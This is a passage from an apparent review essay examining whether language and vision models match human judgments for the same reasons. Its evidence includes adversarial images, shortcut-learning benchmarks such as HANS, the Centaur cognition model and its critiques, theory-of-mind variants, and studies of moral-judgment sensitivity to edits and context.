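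A rival explanation is that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they store more features than they can keep separate, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this with experiments on small artificial networks, but could not measure how much superposition contributes in real networks. The two explanations may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

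### How the same changes affect people

People may have some sensitivity to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. They had altered the copies to make networks classify one as a cat and the other as a truck. They sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People had unlimited time, and since both copies plainly showed an omelette, they couldn't choose between them based on the visible object.

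When images were changed by at most 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, 52% of people's choices were for the copy that the alteration favoured, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the alterations. The human effect is tiny, but it is unlikely to be chance, because 389 people took part and larger changes had larger effects. A general preference for the clearer copy can't explain it either, since people's choices depended on which question they were asked.

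The result suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to these alterations, but that it affects their judgments to very different degrees. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, they made relatively few errors even with changes of up to 16 steps. People also responded more to alterations made with self-attention networks (the type that includes vision transformers) than with convolutional ones. The self-attention alterations contained stronger edges, so some participants may simply have been noticing a faint outline.

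Studies of more visible alterations have reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often tell which label a machine would give to an image made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this success to educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

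### Whether unnatural inputs matter

One objection to these tests is that metamers don't occur in real photographs. A network trained only on photographs was never trained to classify noise, so its output for noise may reveal little about how it recognises cats. Disagreement on such images also doesn't show how often the network and people will disagree in ordinary use.

The usual defense of artificial inputs is that very different models can match human judgments equally well on ordinary ones, as happened with the random Reddit sentences and the random frontal faces. This justifies using artificial inputs to reject a model as a full account of human perception, since a full account should hold for strange images too. But a model's failure on strange images is weaker evidence that it uses different cues from people on ordinary ones. The digit experiment shows the risk of drawing that conclusion,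 since the model that best predicted people's answers overall did worse than standard classifiers on ordinary digits.

The objection also applies to some of this work more than the rest. People had written both the sentence about rust and the one about Vernon Roche, and the computer only paired them. Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen photorealistic faces were varied enough to tell their networks apart. Ilyas and colleagues trained their networks on strange data but tested them on ordinary photographs, so their evidence that useful patterns exist doesn't depend on how networks respond to unnatural images.

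## Tests of language models that give the expected answer

People who write test questions can give away the answers without noticing. In natural language inference, a standard reading test, a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For two large collections of these sentence pairs, paid workers read a first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. Without seeing the first sentences, it chose the right label for 67% of pairs in one collection and 53% in the other, where guessing would get about a third right. Workers who needed a contradiction, for example, often used words like "nobody" or "never", which helped give away the label.

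This shows that a shortcut existed, but a system that sees both sentences might not take it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a different shortcut, answering "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. One item in their test set, HANS, pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, labelled 84% of ordinary pairs correctly. It got nearly all the HANS items right when the second sentence followed from the first, but fewer than 20% when it didn't.

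BERT's training had hardly penalised the shortcut. Among the training pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first, 2,158 fitted the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added items like those in HANS to the training data, most of the failures disappeared, which showed that BERT was able to learn the difference. In a later paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The copies all scored about 84% on ordinary pairs, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS items that swap the subject and object.

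Later models did better on HANS. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with much more pretraining, scored about 89% on ordinary pairs and 77% on HANS. GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored about 78% and 75%. A good score on HANS is now weaker evidence than it was in 2019, because newer models' training data may have included its sentence patterns.

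### Ratings of news outlets, ideas and people

A shortcut eventually produces errors on inference items because they have correct answers, but ratings can often be checked only against other people's ratings, so a model that matches those may never appear to be wrong. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six language models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate the reliability of news outlets. They also had the models and 50 non-experts follow the same procedure, which included choosing criteria and justifying a rating.

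The models often gave ratings similar to people's but justified them differently. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, describes the difference in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. People referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together. He concludes that models match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

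That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which consists of stated reasons. A model might have rated an outlet by name, based on the many comments about the outlet's reputation in its training text, and then listed criteria that played no part in the rating. If so, it relied on reputation, as many people do. Researchers could test this by showing models and people the same article under the names of a trusted outlet and a distrusted one.

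*How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rated students' solutions to practical problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. Seventy-two people with science or engineering degrees rated how original each solution was, explained the rating, and then rated how clever, how uncommon and how remote from everyday ideas it was. About half of them first saw three example solutions with scores. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did the same task. The study measured accuracy against a combined score from at least three earlier expert raters.

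| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the standard, no examples | 0.44 | 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Correlation with the standard, with examples | 0.47 | 0.74 and 0.76 |

The models' ratings were closer to the standard than people's were, which is partly to be expected when an individual's ratings are compared with a pooled score. But the models' originality ratings followed a different pattern. Without examples, they correlated mainly with uncommonness and remoteness, and least with cleverness. People's originality ratings correlated moderately with all three, and seeing examples strengthened the correlation with cleverness and weakened the other two. In the models, examples strengthened all three correlations, some of which reached 0.99.

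At a correlation of 0.99, the three ratings are nearly interchangeable, so the correlations can't show which quality the model used. The models also gave all their ratings in a single answer, so they may just have kept the numbers consistent with one another. Some of the difference could also come from noise, since people who rate less steadily will have lower correlations even if they weigh the qualities in the same way. A better test would be to make a solution more clever but no less common, and see whose originality ratings rose.

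Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study by Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of how models and people decide whom to trust. They compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions from models with those of about 1,000 people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. Both models and people favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. But people blended these traits into one general impression, while the models treated them more like separate scores to add up.

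This is almost the reverse of the creativity result, where the models' ratings of separate qualities merged while people kept them apart. So the two studies don't support a general rule that models judge by components and people judge as a whole. The trust study's clearest evidence of what affected the models' decisions concerns age, religion and gender. Some models lent or donated different amounts when only one of these details changed, so that detail must have affected the decision. People have such biases too, but Dover says the models' biases were more systematic and sometimes stronger. Some models also rewarded a trait that others penalised.

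A model can even match the result of an experiment without matching the people in it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which 843 Americans rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale. Support fell when the proposed housing was an eighth of a mile from home instead of two miles, and it fell by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. Eight open models answered the same questions in the role of people with a specified political party and housing status. The closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, produced a difference of 0.242 points.

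Qwen came close to the average difference, but understated it among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Within a typical group, its answers had only about a tenth of the variance of people's answers. Asking about the nearby housing before the distant housing shifted Qwen's result by 0.367 points, more than the whole effect it was supposed to reproduce. With eight models tested, one might also come close by luck. These results show that the match was fragile, but they don't identify what Qwen based its answers on.

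### Predicting choices in 160 experiments

Centaur is the largest attempt to match human behaviour with a single model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. A typical transcript begins with instructions to choose between two slot machines, then lists which machine the person chose each time and how many points they got. The training changed only a small set of added weights and scored the model only on its predictions of people's choices.

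The researchers scored predictions by their average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(choice | instructions and everything that happened before it)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave a 64% probability to the choice the person went on to make would score 0.44, and one that always gave 57% would score 0.56. Guessing between two options scores 0.69.

The first row of the table covers people whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The other rows cover experiments that were not in the training data. Psychologists built the specialised models for particular kinds of task. Scores are not comparable across rows because the tasks have different numbers of options.

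| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did well in a harder test, in which it played through an experiment using its own choices instead of a person's. In one slot-machine task it earned an average of 54.1 points to people's 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In economic games it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time, but artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time, so it had not just learned to predict any sequence of choices.

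Shah and colleagues cite Centaur as an example of how success on many datasets can strengthen the claim that a model resembles people, because a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain that success. But transcripts of very different experiments can share one cue, the person's earlier choices.

### Centaur without the instructions

Suppose someone choosing between two options repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. Whatever the experiment was about, a model that knew only this habit would have an average negative log-likelihood of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from such links between successive choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when its input described no task, but it underperformed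 in other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks where Centaur had been especially successful. In one of them, people learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another, J, to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points.
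- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the person's sequence of key presses.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the first two changes, and on two of the tasks when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

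The first two tests are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The record of the garden task shows how many points the person got and how many the other choice would have earned, so a reader could work out the task without being told. In the other test, an assistant that follows instructions should obey the order to answer J, but Centaur was trained to predict what a person would do next, and the transcript still showed a person pressing both keys. Someone who understood the order and was asked to predict this person would notice that the person wasn't obeying it, and so wouldn't answer J just because of the order.

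The third test is more convincing, because a bare sequence of key presses contains no mention of trees, gardens or points. Centaur's success shows that a model can beat a specialised theory on some tasks without any information about what the person was responding to. It doesn't show that Centaur ignores that information when it is available, and on all four tasks its predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks that four tasks don't refute the wider programme, but that Liu and Ding have done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

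Choice history is also an unusual shortcut because people do repeat themselves, so a model that expects repetition has learned something true about them. But a person who keeps choosing the left-hand machine may be doing so because it pays well, and a model that predicts each choice from the last one doesn't capture that reason. If the machine stopped paying, the person would have reason to switch, but the model would still predict the left-hand machine. To test this properly, researchers would need to give both people and Centaur new instructions or payoffs and compare how much their responses changed. Schröder and colleagues did this with reworded moral scenarios, but most tests of Centaur have changed only the model's input.

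### What Centaur can do that people cannot

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur showed human limits, rather than whether it made human choices. In a digit-span task, people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it from memory, usually managing about seven. Centaur often recalled 256. In a reaction-time task, it responded accurately in one millisecond, or in any other time the researchers asked for. Bowers and colleagues argue that such results are absurd for a model of human cognition, and that Centaur's developers had mostly tested how well it predicted existing data instead of manipulating experimental conditions to test hypotheses.

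The digit result is good evidence that Centaur lacks whatever makes people forget. Digit span was in its training data, so the test covered a task its developers meant it to handle. But lists of 256 digits are far longer than any people attempt in these experiments, and Centaur may have used the original language model's ability to copy text. Lists of 10 or 12 digits, which most people get wrong, would show whether it has learned the human limit at more realistic lengths. The reaction times are less informative, because Centaur writes the time as a number rather than taking that long to respond.

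Bowers submitted the criticism to *Nature*, which had published the Centaur paper, but the editor rejected it. In a comment on the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Bowers quotes part of the editor's reason: "the authors have acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory". The editor also thought that Centaur should not be expected to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a limited short-term memory. The editor's remark is a second-hand account of the developers' position, and the developers did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before the site published its article. When the Centaur paper came out, Binz said that other researchers needed to validate the model, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*.

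The paper is ambiguous, calling Centaur a model of human cognition but describing turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Some critics think this step is impossible. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it specifies no mental mechanisms and could be trained on behaviour that isn't human. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160 different ones.

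These arguments are right that a prediction is not an explanation, but they can't show which processes Centaur learned. A similar problem arises with the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. Some people plan by considering which planet each spaceship usually reaches, while others just repeat choices that earned treasure. Centaur's simulated players show a similar mixture of strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, but nobody built explicit mechanisms for most of what language models do. The lack of one therefore doesn't show whether Centaur learned something equivalent to planning, which depends on its internal workings.

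*S1CogBench* (2026) gives an example of the hidden failures that Shah and colleagues warn about. It tested eight models on a slot-machine task in which people have either one choice left or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six left, because there is time to use what one learns. People chose that machine 10 percentage points more often with six choices left than with one. All eight models responded significantly less to the number of choices left, but this did not show in their overall scores. If a model's exploration doesn't depend on how long the information will be useful, it could explore as often as people do on average but not for the same reason.

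A predictor can be useful to psychologists even if it works differently from people. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an explanation of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of varying reliability. The original explanation, generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The evidence for the new rule is its fit to people's choices, which doesn't depend on how Centaur made its predictions.

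### Altered stories about false beliefs

A false-belief story tests whether someone can keep track of what another person thinks, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In one version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered "chocolate".

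GPT-3.5 might have been relying on the familiar form of the story, in which the label always misleads, or it might have been tracking Sam's beliefs but failed to work out that people can see through a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation by stating that step in the story. Models then did better, so at least some of the failures occurred because the models didn't infer what Sam could see, rather than because they ignored what Sam knew.

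*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on altered versions of each story as well as the original. Each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the person knew the truth (because she had looked inside the bag, for example), and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on all eight stories. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. A model that always answered with the label would have solved none. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 is a reason not to assume that the models of late 2026 still fail on transparent bags. Those models may also have been trained on text about this particular bag, so a convincing test would need new alterations.

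### Telling random slips from a different cue

When a model answers one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly, the new wording may have removed a cue the model relied on, or the model may have made a random slip that it could just as easily have made on the first version. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* how easily these two explanations can be confused. Their test has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four. Three prompts in each family vary the wording, objects or layout of the first (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

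The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. It would be easy to read the drop from 97% to 86% as a sign that models had learned to answer particular versions of the questions. But two very different models could produce a drop of about that size:

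- One model has a 3% chance of slipping on any prompt, whatever its wording. It gets all four prompts in a family right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time.
- Another model never slips, but in 12% of families it relies on a cue that one of the four prompts lacks, and it always fails that prompt. It gets 97% of prompts right, and all four right in 88% of families.

Only repeating the same prompt would tell the two models apart. The first would usually succeed on a prompt it had just failed, and the second would fail again. Even a repeated failure doesn't prove that the model relied on the wrong cue, because the failed version might just be harder, with smaller objects or a more crowded picture. Researchers would need to change one property at a time and check whether the errors change with it, as they did in HANS. BERT was right on nearly every HANS item where the overlapping words pointed to the correct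 answer and wrong on most of the others, a pattern that random slips could not produce.

In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. A model that miscounts the mugs may be using steam as a cue, just as a person would, but failing to detect it.

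## Moral verdicts when the wording or circumstances change

Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so researchers usually score a model's moral judgments by how closely they match people's. Language models did well on this measure early on. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings of how moral each act was correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers first showed the model 16 other scenarios, and they checked that it had not just memorised the 464.

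They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments might be easy to match because they depend heavily on a few features, such as whether somebody acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. A model may have little trouble detecting these. If GPT-3.5 relied on those features, it shared some of people's reasons. But a model could also do well by relying on loaded words, since a scenario about a theft usually contains the word "stealing". GPT-3.5 did worse when moral considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, for example, but the model didn't.

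A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ greatly from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the same version of GPT-3.5 with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

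One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains some of this difference, because the average of hundreds of ratings can take almost any value even if each person picks a whole number. But it doesn't explain why the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. These results don't show what the models based their ratings on, because a model that considered exactly what people consider, but exaggerated, would also give ratings that were too extreme.

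### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues predicted that agreement would fail when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. To test this, they changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him".

In the study, 374 Americans were randomly assigned to rate either the original scenarios or the edited ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets ten times. They received the same instructions as people, plus some rated examples. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and from 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones.

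The edits changed people's mean rating of a scenario by 2.20 points on average. They changed GPT-4o mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The table gives mean ratings before and after six of the edits.

| Edit | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
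| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Taking a shortcut on → running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

The edit moved people's average across zero in eight of the 30 scenarios and GPT-4o mini's in none.

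The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios were easy to get because people, on average, rated every act as clearly good or clearly bad. All 30 average ratings were at least 1.96 points from zero. A program that gave one score to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages, even though it would not distinguish a minor wrong from a serious one.

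The drop in correlation from 0.97 to 0.46 is also a little misleading. People's average ratings were closer to zero for all 30 edited scenarios than for the originals, and 28 were within two points of zero. A narrower spread usually lowers the correlation, even if a model's errors stay the same size. The changes in individual ratings are therefore better evidence than the drop in correlation.

A model might understand an edited sentence but assume it contains a typo. "To shave him" could easily be a typo for "to shame him", and a model that corrected it would give the original rating. According to the instructions, surprising words were not errors, but a small model might not apply this rule reliably.

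Some of the edited scenarios don't look like misprints, though, so misprints can't easily explain their ratings. Running on a marathon course in order to win is normal, yet GPT-4o mini rated it −3.90, slightly worse than taking a shortcut. It also rated looking for the key to a lost briefcase as highly as looking for the briefcase's owner. But the model didn't ignore meaning altogether, since its rating rose by more than two points when the traps were for rats instead of cats.

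Some people may have corrected the sentences too. On average, participants still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, although their ratings varied much more than for the original. Ratings also varied more for most of the other edited scenarios, so some averages near zero may combine ratings from people who read the same sentence differently.

GPT-4o mini's rating of the beard-cutting hardly changed with the aim, so the aim of shaming the elder was probably not the reason for its rating. The model may have rated cutting off an elder's beard as bad enough in itself, or it may have responded to the general wording of the sentence. Earlier research makes the second explanation plausible. MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* cites a 2022 study in which models judging when to break a rule relied heavily on literal rules and associations with particular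 words.

Centaur's extra training on millions of human choices made little difference here. Its ratings of the edited scenarios had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it was built from. These two models responded more to the edits than the GPT models did, but not in the way people did. When Schröder and colleagues used ratings of the original scenarios to predict ratings of the edited ones, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line, for both Centaur and Llama.

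All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a retest on current leading models. As with the transparent-bag story, a retest would need new edits, because newer models may have been trained on the published ones.

### Changing the circumstances of a dilemma

The edited scenarios tested whether models detect a change in the act itself. Moral judgments can also depend on the circumstances in which the same act takes place. Someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas of this kind, in which one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill".

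They started with 680 dilemmas and used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each. After they had dropped unworkable variations and checked the rest by hand, 302 dilemmas remained. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. The two options stayed the same. The measure of a variation's effect is

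shift = p(break the rule | varied dilemma) − p(break the rule | original dilemma)

where p is the probability that the model chooses to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer estimated it from 60 answers per dilemma, using three ways of asking the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. If a model broke the rule in 12 of the 60 answers to the original and 21 of the 60 to the variation, the shift would be 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

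Nearly all the models became more willing to break rules, and most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. Models that strongly favoured following rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. On average, the models shifted most when the variation spelled out consequences and least when it involved relationships.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's average shift was 0.122 for relationships, 0.105 for emotion and 0.083 for consequences, the reverse of the models' order. The models' overall shifts were about the same size as people's, so comparing only overall size would not have revealed this difference.

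But the survey is too small to establish people's order with confidence. If it divided the 132 people evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 judged each version. By a rough calculation, the difference between 0.122 and 0.083 would then have a standard error of about 0.03, so it could be due to chance. The models' order also came from the full set of dilemmas, not just the 20 that people judged.

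Sauter and Schirmer then compared how well models matched people on the original dilemmas with how well they matched people's shifts. For the originals, they sorted people's and models' answers into following the rule, breaking it or undecided, and measured how often they matched. For the shifts, they calculated rank correlations across dilemmas. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Match on original dilemmas | Consequences | Emotion | Relationships |
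|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, matched people least often on the original dilemmas, but its shifts in judgment correlated most strongly with theirs when the consequences or emotion changed. Agreement on a dilemma therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on what would change the verdict.

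But these correlations are very uncertain. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to be about 0.45 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only three in the table are. With 33 people per version, the measured shift on a single dilemma could easily be off by 0.12, which is as large as people's average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would have a fairly low correlation with such noisy measurements. A low correlation here is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people, although a high one is some evidence of similarity.

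All three variations also gave more reason to break the rule. A model that became more willing to break rules whenever a description got longer or more dramatic would have shifted in the same direction. Adding equally long but irrelevant details would help to rule this out, as would variations that gave more reason to follow the rule. (Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by altering its internal activity.)

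The models in this study seem more responsive than the ones that rated Schröder and colleagues' edited scenarios. This may be because the variations made the new consideration explicit, by adding phrases about lives lost or terrified screams, while many of the edits left the most loaded words in place. That is only a guess, though, because the two studies also used different kinds of questions and mostly different models.

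### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Both studies made changes that should matter to a moral judgment. A model could pass such a test by changing its answer whenever anything changes. Testing only irrelevant changes has a similar problem, because a model could pass by never changing its answer. GPT-4o mini's average change of 0.42 points would have looked like good consistency if Schröder and colleagues' edits had been irrelevant.

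Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) propose combining the two kinds of test in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They want researchers to test moral competence as well as moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In this report's terms, competence depends on the operative reason.

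The main obstacle is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Models have learned from text that includes many standard moral questions and discussions of them, so a sensible verdict and explanation could be copied from what somebody else wrote. To make this less likely, the researchers suggest using questions that models haven't seen before and can't answer well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

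They also suggest changing many details of each question, some morally relevant and others not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. Its verdict should not depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday, since the day makes no moral difference.

Models have often changed their moral verdicts when only the wording or format of a question changed. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. If a model answers "no" to both "Should I report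 my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", the form of the question must be affecting its answers.

Which details are relevant can itself be a moral question. Nearly everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant, but people disagree about whether it is right to break a rule for a relative that one wouldn't break for a stranger. If people's verdicts change more than models' verdicts when family is involved, some would call the models insensitive, and others would call the people biased. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral norms vary between cultures and domains, and suggest that evaluations may have to be specific to each culture. A model could also pass a test of competence without being similar to people, since it could respond to every relevant consideration but weigh them differently.

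Checking only the direction of a change avoids some of these disputes. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, describes such a test in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He and his colleagues wrote 100 sets of seven statements. Each statement in a set had more of a desirable feature than the one before, such as the number of people who get help, or less of an undesirable one. Models then chose 20 times between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable statement over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less desirable one from the same set.

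When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. But the best models scored only 70% to 80% on how consistently their choices followed that order, and one model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant scored 10%. Apparently a model can recognise that one outcome is better than another without its choices consistently reflecting the difference. Some of the inconsistency could be chance, though, because there were only 20 choices per comparison.

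### Picking out what matters in a case

People have to notice a relevant consideration before they can give it the right weight, and most tests make noticing easy. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlighted the morally relevant features. If the writer of a scenario leaves out irrelevant details and uses words like "steal", the model has much less to notice for itself.

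In the first experiment in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), six models and a group of non-experts analysed 12 published scenarios, listing the morally relevant features and explaining why each mattered. Another 590 people compared pairs of these analyses. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any part of the task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

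The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. The researchers' estimates imply that judges would prefer its list of features to a non-expert's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

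This suggests that some models had relied on the help that standard scenarios provide, but the new scenarios were unfamiliar as well as noisier, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The researchers had also picked the best human answer to each scenario, so the human answers were better than typical ones. And the judges didn't rate professional philosophers' answers significantly higher than non-experts', so they may not have been good at recognising good moral analysis.

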